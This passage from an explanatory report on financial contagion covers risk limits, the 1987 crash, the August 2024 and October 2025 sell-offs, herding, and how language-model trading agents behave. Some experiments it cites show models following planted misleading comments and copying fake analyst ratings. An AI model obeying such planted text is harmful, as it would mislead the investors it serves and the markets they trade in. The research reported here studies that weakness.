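Firms with plenty of capital buy when others sell, which reduces volatility, while firms with little capital have to sell into a falling market, which increases it. In a simulated example, prices rose further and then crashed harder with these firms in the market than without them. An earlier simulation in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) also produced deeper and longer troughs when traders had VaR limits. These results are a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because Danielsson and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration and had not yet estimated them from market data.

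The limit also encourages firms to borrow more in calm times. In the model, the ratio of a firm's assets to its capital is 1 / VaR, where VaR is a fraction of its assets. A firm with a VaR of 5% can hold assets worth 20 times its capital. If VaR doubles to 10%, it can hold only 10 times its capital and must sell half its assets, even if it has lost nothing.

Forced selling also raises correlations. A firm that breaches its limit because shares have fallen can reduce its risk by selling something else, so unrelated assets fall together. In *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2009) derived such correlations even for assets with independent outside shocks. Holders of similar share portfolios had a related problem in August 2007. Higher correlation then raises measured risk. A portfolio split equally between two uncorrelated, equally volatile assets becomes 41%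 more volatile if they become perfectly correlated, even if neither asset has become more volatile.

Danielsson and colleagues consider it harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days to treat price movements like roulette, where bets don't affect the outcome. But a risk model fitted to those calm days is likely to fail on the other days, when many firms reach their limits and sell the same assets at once. Crisis data help little because there were fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international turmoil in about fifty years, each with different causes. Danielsson and colleagues expect models to underestimate risk before a crisis and overestimate it during one.

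### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%. Much of the later argument concerned portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from the Black–Scholes formula. It produced the same kind of forced selling as risk limits do, but it reacted to prices rather than measured volatility. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, by a member of the official inquiry's staff, explains that portfolio insurers were imitating an option. They lost money by buying back when the market rose, but expected to lose less than a real option would have cost.

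The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by Nicholas Brady, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Under a typical formula, an insurer would sell over 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%. The market fell by about that much between Wednesday and Friday, after poor trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers. By Friday evening, insurers should have sold at least $12 billion under their formulas, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

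On that Monday, insurers sold just under $2 billion of the $21 billion of shares traded in New York. They also sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. Together these sales made up about 15% of all trading in the two markets.

The insurers' share of trading does not measure how much of the price fall they caused. Their $6 billion of sales was about 0.2% of the value of all American shares. For those sales alone to explain the crash, each 0.1% of the market sold would have had to lower prices by about 11%. That is hard to believe unless other investors also sold or stopped buying, and the task force found that many did. Some traders knew roughly how much the insurers still had to sell and sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual funds sold because their customers wanted their money back.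 The expectation of forced sales may therefore have lowered prices as much as the forced sales themselves.

A pause in futures trading on the Tuesday offers some evidence that the insurers' selling pushed share prices down. The Chicago exchange closed its futures market at 12:15, which cut off most of the insurers, and the Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the insurers' absence may not explain the whole rise, because the pause also meant that traders no longer saw futures priced alarmingly far below shares, and it sent buyers who might have chosen cheap futures back to shares.

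The task force concluded that price-insensitive selling by insurers and a few mutual funds had played a prominent part. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates futures markets, was more sceptical. It argued that the supposed cascade between insurers and arbitrage traders was at most a brief and limited adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from the general fall and did not cause it. London shares were down 10% by midday, before New York opened, which gives this view some support. American funds did some of the selling in London to get ahead of the selling they expected at home, though the task force put one such group's sales at only about $90 million.

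Rule-driven selling probably made the crash much faster and deeper, but the inquiries' figures do not allow anyone to say by how many points.

### The volatility spike of 5 August 2024

Like the hedge funds of October 1998, many of the forced sellers in August 2024 had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy assets elsewhere, a strategy called the carry trade. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), roughly estimates that these trades had reached ¥40 trillion, or $250 billion. Carry trades earn small, steady profits while prices are calm and lose heavily when volatility jumps.

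The Bank of Japan raised interest rates at the end of July, and on Friday 2 August the United States published somewhat disappointing employment figures. On Monday Japan's TOPIX share index fell by 12%. Japan's clearing house, which guarantees trades on the exchange, required 60% to 80% more margin on bets that share indices would rise. A trader who had posted only the old minimum and had no spare cash would have had to sell 38% to 44% of the position. Aquilina and colleagues take Bitcoin's fall of up to 20% as a sign that small investors were also selling unrelated assets to meet margin calls.

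The VIX, an index of the expected volatility of American shares that the exchange operator Cboe calculates from option prices, rose by 180% to almost 66 before the American market opened. It had reached that level before only in the crises of 2008 and 2020. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024) traces much of the rise to the way Cboe calculates the index. The formula uses the midpoint between the prices at which dealers offer to buy and sell an option, even if nobody trades. In one of the paper's examples, a dealer offers to buy at 5 cents and sell at 15, so the midpoint is 10. If the market becomes thin and the dealer changes those prices to 10 and 30 cents, the midpoint doubles to 20.

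Options that pay out only after a large fall in shares accounted for about 86% of the spike. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for some of them exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with about 25% on other days. Once normal trading began, the VIX dropped quickly and ended the day near 39. A fund that set its holdings in inverse proportion to the VIX would have cut them by 64% if it had calculated them at the peak, but by only about 40% at the close. According to Bloomberg (2024), Cboe accepted that thin trading had contributed to the spike but said that fear of contagion justified the rise.

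Not all automatic trading added to the fall. Todorov and Vilkov found that option dealers began Monday's regular session with positions they would normally hedge by buying shares when prices fell and selling when prices rose. Such hedging has a negative loop gain, meaning that it counteracts price moves.

The best evidence for amplification is that the fall was large for such minor news and soon reversed. By Friday the TOPIX had recovered most of Monday's loss, and American shares had recovered all of theirs. If the news had lowered the value of Japanese companies by 12%, prices should have stayed down. But part of the recovery may have been a response to new information, since a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan said on Wednesday that the bank would not raise rates while markets were unstable.

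No comparable figure exists for the share of selling caused by risk limits and margin calls. *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (BIS Quarterly Review, 2024) found that hedge funds had become more exposed to the markets at the centre of the turmoil, but its data stop before August. Aquilina and colleagues thought investors had closed only some of their carry trades.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

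Crypto exchanges provide better data because software closes the positions and some exchanges publish every trade. Their most popular product is the perpetual future, a bet on a cryptocurrency's price with no end date. Traders often make these bets with borrowed money, and if a trader's margin falls below a set level, the exchange sells the position at whatever price it can get.

On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that within hours exchanges had liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts. Bitcoin fell 18% from its record high, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The total liquidated is uncertain. Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counted only $9.89 billion by 03:00 UTC the next morning,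 70% of it within 40 minutes. But Proof of Talk reports that the Financial Stability Institute, part of the BIS, treats $19 billion as a minimum because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second.

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used the public records of one exchange, Hyperliquid, to measure the loop gain directly:

g = price fall per dollar of forced selling × forced selling per unit of price fall.

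In the half-hour after the crash began, $100 million of forced selling was associated with a price fall of about 0.33%, and a fall of that size triggered about $19.5 million of further forced selling. The gain was therefore about 0.2, the highest of any period that day. At that gain, each dollar of initial forced selling leads to $1.25 of forced selling in total, including the initial dollar.

A second estimate of the gain is 0.12, based on comparing the $644 million of forced sales on the open market in the first half-hour with the $733 million over nearly 16 hours. This is probably too low, because it counts all forced sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock. The software reacts within seconds, so early liquidations must have set off others within that half-hour.

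Hyperliquid also has a backstop that takes over failing positions without selling them on the open market. It absorbed 63% of the forced selling after the crash began. In the worst minute, the exchange force-sold $641 million of positions, but only $64 million of that reached the market. Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange closes winning bets on the other side when it cannot otherwise cover the losers' losses. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the positions closed this way that day at $2.05 billion, concentrated within five minutes.

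On Hyperliquid, then, liquidations triggered by earlier liquidations seem to have added at most about a quarter to the forced selling. Garcia Seuma attributes the severity of the crash mainly to the size of the shock, the number of positions that lay just below the market price, and the disappearance of buyers. On average, a trade of a given size moved prices on Hyperliquid three to nine times as far as before. The low loop gain means that most of the forced sales followed from the first large fall rather than from other forced sales. Rules also drove many of the first liquidations, so their total contribution to the selling was not limited to that quarter.

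The largest gap in this evidence is that Garcia Seuma did not measure how exchanges affect each other. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance, a larger exchange, and cause liquidations there, which then lower the price on Hyperliquid. Garcia Seuma expects the gain to be higher on exchanges without a backstop.

Gain measured before a price fall was of little use in predicting how much the fall would grow. The theory of loop gain predicts that falls with a higher estimated gain beforehand grow more, with a slope of 1. Garcia Seuma tested this across more than 150 price falls, and the main estimate of the slope was −0.24, with a range from −0.77 to 0.28. The gain estimates for most of these falls relied on indirect data about borrowed positions, but the result still fits the worked example, in which gain measured on ordinary days does not predict the reaction to a large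 shock.

### Why firms keep the limits

Without limits, losses can spread to people who never took the risk. Suppose a trader puts up $10 for a $100 position. If the exchange sells after an 8% fall, the trader loses $8 and nobody else loses anything. If it waits and the price falls by 15%, somebody else has to cover the remaining $5. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges liquidate positions to remove them before they become insolvent, but that in a severe crash nobody may be able to carry out the sale.

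The same argument applies to banks. *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk* (Daníelsson and Zigrand, 2006) models investors who borrow too much because others bear part of the cost if the system fails. In their model, VaR rules can make such a failure less likely, but they also make prices more volatile and assets harder to sell. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* finds that a VaR rule can deepen a recession by reducing lending, but that under certain conditions it softens the effect of defaults on banks.

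Two episodes partly support the defence. No clearing house defaulted in October 1987, despite rumours that one might, and in August 2024 clearing houses and their members handled the larger margins without official help. But the central bank had to promise cash in 1987, so the limits alone may not have been enough.

The defence is weaker for limits that loosen in calm times. A firm that borrows as much as a low VaR allows in quiet markets has little room when volatility rises, and the limit then forces it to sell positions the same limit had allowed. Higher margins in calm periods would leave less to sell in a crisis, but they would also make ordinary trading more expensive.

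## How shared models make market participants act alike

Risk limits do the most harm when many firms hold the same assets and have to sell them together. Firms can end up with the same assets by copying other investors, or by using the same model or data and so reaching the same decision separately. Economists call both herding. Hiding investors' trades from one another would stop the copying but would not affect investors who share a model.

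### Copying and information cascades

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that sensible people can copy one another into a mistake. Suppose investors decide in turn whether to renew a short-term loan to a company. The company is as likely to be sound as unsound, and each investor's private research gives the right answer 70% of the time. Investors can see earlier investors' decisions but not their findings. The company is in fact sound, but the first two investors' research gives the wrong answer.

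| Investor | Result of own research | Earlier decisions | Chance that the company is sound, given both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsound | None | 30% | Withdraw |
| 2 | Unsound | One withdrawal | 16% | Withdraw |
| 3 | Sound | Two withdrawals | 30% | Withdraw |
| 4 | Sound | Three withdrawals | 30% | Withdraw |

The third investor would withdraw whatever their research showed, so the fourth learns nothing from their decision. The fourth is then in the same position and also withdraws, as does everyone after that, in what is called an information cascade. This happens even if a thousand of these later investors privately find the company sound. In this example, about 16% of cascades end in the wrong decision, if investors with evenly balanced evidence follow their own research. If all the investors had pooled their results, they would almost never have been wrong.

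Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that a moving price makes cascades harder to start. Suppose the investors instead trade a bond that will pay £100 if the company is sound and nothing if it is not. After two sales, the price falls to about £16. The third investor, whose research was favourable, values the bond at £30 and buys it, which reveals what they found. Avery and Zemsky also found that herding can return if traders are unsure whether anyone has real news.

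Depositors and short-term lenders have no such price to stop them, because they are repaid in full until the money runs out. Cascades therefore explain runs better than falls in share prices. They are also fragile, since the whole queue in the example relies on two people's research and one credible public score could reverse the cascade.

### How many independent traders a market has

When traders share a model, the damage depends on how closely their errors match. Independent errors mostly cancel out, because some traders pay too much while others sell too cheaply. Suppose that each of N traders makes an error with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two traders' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

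σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

For independent traders ρ is zero, and the variance is σ²/N. The correlated group is therefore only as good at cancelling errors as a smaller group of independent traders, whose number is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 traders and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 traders | 100 traders | 1,000 traders | Limit for any number |
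|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of independent traders cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so adding more traders eventually adds almost no new opinions. If each of 1,000 traders mistakenly buys or sells about £1 million of shares, their net error is typically about £32 million when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about £318 million, so the market has to absorb ten times as much mistaken trading.

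The formula measures the correlation between traders' errors rather than between their trades. Traders who all buy a share because it is underpriced act alike without making a common error, and their buying moves the price closer to the share's value. The formula also gives every trader the same weight, so it overstates the independence of a market with a few very large funds.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, applied the formula to real predictions. From February to November 2026, an automated system collected daily calls separately from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on up to 24 large American stocks, most of them technology companies. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were to buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, making the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. A majority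 vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% for independent models of the same accuracy.

These figures probably overstate how similarly the models reason. When three models all answer "buy", they are right or wrong together, so a shared tendency to answer "buy" can by itself produce a correlation near 1. Zhang also excluded "hold" answers, which removes many days on which the models gave different answers. Still, whatever the reason for the agreement, the second and third models add almost nothing for someone who follows the majority vote.

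### When a more accurate model leaves everyone worse off

A shared model may fail for everyone at once when conditions change, which is the usual objection to it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing can also do harm when conditions stay normal, even if the model is more accurate than what it replaces. They use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

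A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two banks can each fund one start-up from a list of hundreds, only one of which is outstanding. Each bank's own analysts rank that company first 60% of the time and otherwise place it far down the list. An algorithm that both banks can buy ranks it first 80% of the time. The banks choose in random order, and the second cannot fund the company the first chose.

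| Method | Bank A's chance of funding the best company | Bank B's chance | Chance that either bank funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own analysts | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Bank A does better with the algorithm whatever bank B does. If B relies on analysts, the algorithm raises A's chance of getting the best company from 42% to 56%, and if B uses the algorithm, it raises A's chance from 36% to 40%. The same is true for B, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of the 42% it had when both relied on analysts. When the algorithm misses the best company, both banks miss it, whereas with separate analysts the second bank could still have found it.

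Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers two firms that each hire one candidate, and assumes two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. This gives the firm that chooses second a reason to prefer its own ranking. The other condition is that this firm does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, although they would hire better candidates in total without it.

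The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. At 90% accuracy, each bank in the example would have a 45% chance, which is better than 42%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but leaves the question open for other models.

The result applies most directly to decisions such as lending, where an opportunity taken by one firm is no longer available to others. Investors who agree can all buy shares in the same company, but they pay more when they buy together and get less when they sell together.

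### August 2007

That cost became very large for some hedge funds in the week of 6 August 2007. These funds used statistical models to pick shares, buying those the models rated as cheap and betting against those rated as expensive. Because the two sides roughly balanced, a general rise or fall in the market should have affected the funds little. Yet several well-known funds lost large sums within days, and the losses began while the market was rising.

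Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT investigated the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. They could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind as the funds' own, which bought the previous day's losers and bet against its winners. The simulated strategy lost 1.2% on Tuesday, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. The S&P 500 rose about 2% over Tuesday and Wednesday.

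Borrowing turned these losses into a crisis. As more money went into such strategies, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds that wanted to keep their returns up had to borrow more. A fund with $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short for every dollar of its own would have lost about a quarter of its money in the three days before the rebound.

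Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds sold quickly, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. The large funds also had to buy back shares they had bet against, which raised the prices of those shares. Similar funds lost on both sides and had to reduce their positions, which spread the losses. Friday's rebound supports this account, since losses caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed so quickly. In a later study of individual trades, Khandani and Lo found signs that the selling had begun in July and that market makers withdrew from 8 August, which made the remaining sales more damaging.

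The evidence for this account is indirect, because it comes from simulated portfolios and price patterns, but it suggests that funds can act alike without using identical software. The funds in this case had built their models separately, but from similar data and similar published research. They also did not need to copy one another, which would have been difficult because an outsider could not easily tell who was selling or why.

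Similar holdings would have done less harm without the borrowing. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model to make a related argument about AI. In their analysis, AI amplifies existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash, rather than creating new ones. They attribute this partly to firms using common data and reacting quickly.

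### Common risk platforms

Many investors also measure their risks with the same software. The best-known example is Aladdin, a platform that the asset manager BlackRock built for its own use and then sold to other firms. In 2013 *The Economist* put the assets managed with Aladdin at $15 trillion, about 7% of the world's shares, bonds and loans. In 2020 the *Financial Times* counted $21.6 trillion from only a third of the platform's 240 clients.

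These figures measure how widely investors use the platform, not whether its users trade alike. BlackRock says that clients make their own investment decisions. Two clients who see the same estimate of volatility may have different holdings, capital and limits, so one may have to sell while the other has room to buy. Clients would be most likely to act together if an error in the platform misstated the risk of an asset that many of them held in amounts near their limits. Testing whether Aladdin's users trade alike would require comparing their trades with those of similar firms that use other software, which the published totals do not allow.

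### Do language models copy people?

Experiments can separate copying from the effects of shared models more clearly, because the experimenter decides what each trader sees. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier laboratory trading experiment with 32 finance professionals. Each trader had received a private signal about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. Hansen and Lee gave almost the same instructions to four language models: two versions of Claude, one of Llama and Amazon's Nova Pro.

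| Behaviour | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed private information | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | About 20% | 0–9% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the language models did ignore their private signals, they tended to trade against the market trend.

Following the crowd is sometimes wise because earlier trades can contain useful information, as the first two withdrawals did in the loan example. The models gave this information too little weight, so Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, as a stand-in for the tuning that a financial firm might do. The models then joined cascades when doing so was profitable, though they remained reluctant to follow the herd. A firm could therefore increase herding by instructing its models to pursue profit more effectively.

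The colours used to label the signals also affected the models' decisions. Replacing the original experiment's neutral colours with green for a probable high value and red for a probable low one barely changed the results. With green and red reversed, the models made very few decisions that fitted their information. Models trained on similar text may share such associations, so an unusual colour scheme or phrase could mislead many of them in the same way.

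Other research found much more copying. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study *Fin-Bias* (2026) showed that models largely copy whatever analyst rating appears in a report, even a fake one. Analysts usually state their rating in the first sentence, so it is hard to miss. If thousands of investors gave the same report to their models, the models could repeat one analyst's mistake, even without access to other investors' trades.

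The two findings are compatible because the models had different things to copy. Hansen and Lee's models received other traders' decisions alongside a private signal known to be informative. The models in *Fin-Bias* received an expert's opinion as part of the material they had to assess. Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. Hansen and Lee's result also depends on giving each trader a separate signal, and real investors who use the same news service may have no such private information.

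### Shared information, accurate and misleading

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when language models share information. They first gave seven models 64 trading situations and separated each model's response into two parts. One part corrected the price, for example by buying a share worth $120 that was selling for $100. The other part was everything the price gap did not explain, such as a reaction to recent trends or analysts' views.

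This unexplained part was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several suppliers may give less protection than it seems. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance of the unexplained part below about 0.010, roughly half of a single model's 0.021. By the effective-number formula, an unlimited supply of such models would count as about two independent ones. The link with capability is less certain because it comes from only 21 pairs, all drawn from the same seven models.

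Ross and colleagues then put the models into a simulated market for one share, with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Each trader saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value. As language models replaced the noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Acting alike helped here because the traders were all correcting the same mispricing.

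In another version, every trader also read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling the trader to use a lower figure. The more language models there were, the less accurate the price became. With only language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. When the eight comments were neutral, all of the three models' orders did.

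The misleading comments were unusually strong because they were unanimous and persistent, while real commentary usually contains some disagreement. They also included an instruction, so the test measured obedience as well as judgement. The comparison still shows that the effect of correlation depends on the quality of what traders share, which testing one model at a time would not reveal. Each simulated market contained only one model family, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have performed better.

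### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, looked for how many similar agents it takes to turn a shared reaction into a crash. They first gave three language models a position of 300 shares in a company and an unsourced headline about regulators investigating its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When a model sold, it nearly always sold the whole position.

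Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with agents that followed these measured responses. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. The table shows how often the headline caused a fall of at least 5% when the agents followed DeepSeek's responses.

| Number of agents | Simulations with a crash |
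|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 | 100% |

The other two models gave similar results. In the same simulated market, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The 300 agents owned just 90,000 shares in total but caused a larger fall because all their orders arrived within four minutes.

The results for Luna help separate the causes of herding. Without a headline, Luna never traded in response to price changes, so its agents could not have been copying one another's sales. They still crashed the market in every simulation with 300 agents, because they had all read the same headline. DeepSeek's agents also sold as prices fell once they were losing money, which could deepen a crash started by something else.

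The models did not share every mistake. When Wang and Saxena replayed a fake press release that had briefly cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000, all three models sold every time. But given a false 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account, DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold, while Luna nearly always held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. A market with many Luna agents would therefore be safer from some false reports but not from others.

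The threshold of 200 to 300 agents is specific to this simulated share, which Wang and Saxena describe as thinly traded. If it took ten times as many shares to move the price by the same amount, and the other traders bought ten times as many, the threshold would be about ten times as high. A crash in a large company's shares would require far more agents, or agents with larger positions.

### Does mixing models help?

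If identical models cause the trouble, using different ones seems the obvious remedy. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found that this does not always work. They repeated a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast an asset's price for 50 periods, with 15 language models in place of people. The forecasts determined the price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05,

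where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. A one-point rise in the average forecast raises the price by 0.95 points, so in the terms used earlier the loop gain is 0.95, and even a mistaken forecast comes close to being right.

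In markets with six copies of one model, the most advanced models generally agreed on the fundamental value of 60, while some others produced bubbles in which the price rose above 300. Markets that mixed different models were less predictable. The same mixture could stay near 60 in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next, sometimes when only a minority of its models produced bubbles in single-model markets. Advanced models that had forecast the fundamental value began to follow trends when placed alongside trend-followers, which could raise their profits but made prices less stable. Each model had good reason to predict the others' forecasts, but it received only past prices and so could not copy their decisions directly.

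The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran auctions among agents based on 14 language models. The agents' forecasts relied heavily on recent price changes, and the agents traded closely in line with those forecasts, unlike many human investors. Instructions designed to suppress these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made bubbles larger. Firms that use different models may therefore still act alike if they use the same popular instructions.

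### Meng and Chen's model of adoption and feedback

The experiments take the number of AI traders as given. In April 2026 Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen published a model that also considers why firms adopt AI and how adoption might increase risk. They have since replaced that version with an empirical study, *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026), which treats the mechanism as an interpretation that the data do not test. The original model combines adoption, correlation and feedback in one formula:

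M = 1 / (1 − r), with r = φρβ / λ.

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ measures how much noise their AI signals share, β is how strongly predictions feed back into the market, and λ is the price impact of trading. M is the factor by which the system multiplies a shock, so r is the loop gain. If AI signals were independent, or if predictions had no effect on the market, r would be zero and the shock would not grow.

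In Meng and Chen's model, M rises faster and faster as adoption increases. If managers fear that their careers will suffer when they deviate from their competitors and do worse, a small increase in that fear can make adoption jump. The jump is hard to reverse because people who rely on AI lose the skill to judge investments themselves, which makes returning to human judgement less attractive.

These conclusions depend on assumptions that the model does not test. Meng and Chen assumed that AI signals contain common noise, that predictions feed back into the market and that human judgement gets worse as people rely on AI. They also chose the curves that make correlation and feedback rise with adoption. The jump is hard to reverse because people lose skill, so that result is only as reliable as the assumption that they do.

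The numbers are also uncertain. In the April version, Meng and Chen used 0.70 for φ, 0.60 for ρ and 0.28 for β, and estimated r at between 0.15 and 0.35, so shocks grow by 18% to 54%. They estimated β from how slowly gaps closed between share prices and values based on analysts' forecasts, but acknowledged that such gaps could also close slowly because investors learn gradually. Each signal gives the shared noise a weight of ρ, so if shared and private noise are equally large, the correlation to use in the effective-number formula is ρ², not ρ. With ρ at 0.60, that correlation is 0.36, and any number of AI users would count as at most about three independent ones.

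The treatment of λ is harder to defend. A high λ means that each trade moves the price a lot, yet the formula divides by λ, so a thinner market has a lower loop gain. In measurements from the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, a larger price impact raised the gain because each forced sale caused a bigger price drop. Meng and Chen also describe the market as losing depth when adoption rises, but in their equations λ falls, which means depth increases. Their prediction that risk accelerates with adoption relies partly on this fall in λ, so it needs a clearer justification.

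The April version cited as evidence a rise in correlations between assets during crashes, from 0.72 in 2010 to 0.88 in 2024, but these figures came from the model, not from measurements. In a simulation with 500 institutions, the largest loss grew from 13.8% to 39.8% when Meng and Chen raised both adoption and ρ. When they let the institutions choose, adoption rose from 10% to about 40%, well short of a full monoculture.

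### From simulations to live markets

The simulations show that shared models can move prices together, but the experimenter chooses most of the conditions that determine how much. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, while Ross and colleagues had all traders read the same comments. These choices largely explain why the first study found independence and the second a common error. Real investors have some information in common and some of their own. Results from the simulated markets that central banks are preparing in Project Logos will also depend on such choices.

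Researchers also choose how much of the trading AI controls. Ross and colleagues raised this proportion to 100%, whereas few British financial firms let AI agents execute trades at all. How other traders would respond is uncertain. In Wang and Saxena's market, they followed a fixed rule and bought whenever the stock became cheap. Real traders might recognise a false headline and buy sooner, or they might withdraw as market makers did in August 2007. Firms also replace their models often, so a result for a model from early 2025 may not hold for its successors.

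Evidence from actual funds is still inconclusive. In the November version of their paper, Meng and Chen compared American funds whose advisers disclosed using AI in investment research or decisions with funds whose advisers did not. After controlling for similar holdings and fund size, they found that returns moved together slightly less in the AI group. However, funds in the AI group overlapped slightly more in which shares they sold in each of three months: March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025. All of these differences had margins of error that included zero.

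By one measure, the portfolios of large American investors became 67% more alike between 2013 and 2025. Without the ten largest stocks, the increase was only 13%, so much of it reflects the growth of a few very large companies rather than a general convergence of opinion.

The fund comparison also depends on unreliable labels. When Meng and Chen had a second AI model classify the advisers' disclosures, its labels matched the first model's only weakly. The filings do not show when an adviser began using AI, which model it used or whether anyone followed the output. Advisers in the AI group may therefore use different models, and some in the comparison group may share a model they did not disclose.

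## What fast automated trading does to a shock

Funds that share a model tend to sell at the same time. How far the price then falls depends partly on how soon others can buy. A trading program can read a headline or a price, send an order and cancel its offers to buy within a few thousandths of a second. A pension fund manager who thinks the price is too low may need an hour to check the news, find cash and get approval.

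Exchanges list traders' standing offers to buy and sell, called quotes, in an electronic order book. The depth of a market is the amount quoted near the current price. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often and seldom hold anything for long. They supply much of the depth, and most of them can cancel their quotes at any moment.

Suppose that investors want to sell £100 million of an invented company's shares. High-frequency traders will hold at most £10 million of them, slower investors buy £5 million a minute, and every £10 million left without a buyer lowers the price by 1%. If the sale takes T minutes, the price falls by

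(100 − 10 − 5T) / 10 per cent.

The sale does not move the price if it takes 18 minutes, but lowers it by 7% if it takes four. If the high-frequency traders cancel their quotes and sell £10 million of their own shares, the price falls by 9% over the four minutes. The price recovers as slower investors arrive, because nothing has happened to the company. The example assumes that these investors keep buying at the same pace, although a sudden fall may attract some and frighten others.

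### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published a joint report that September, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of it.

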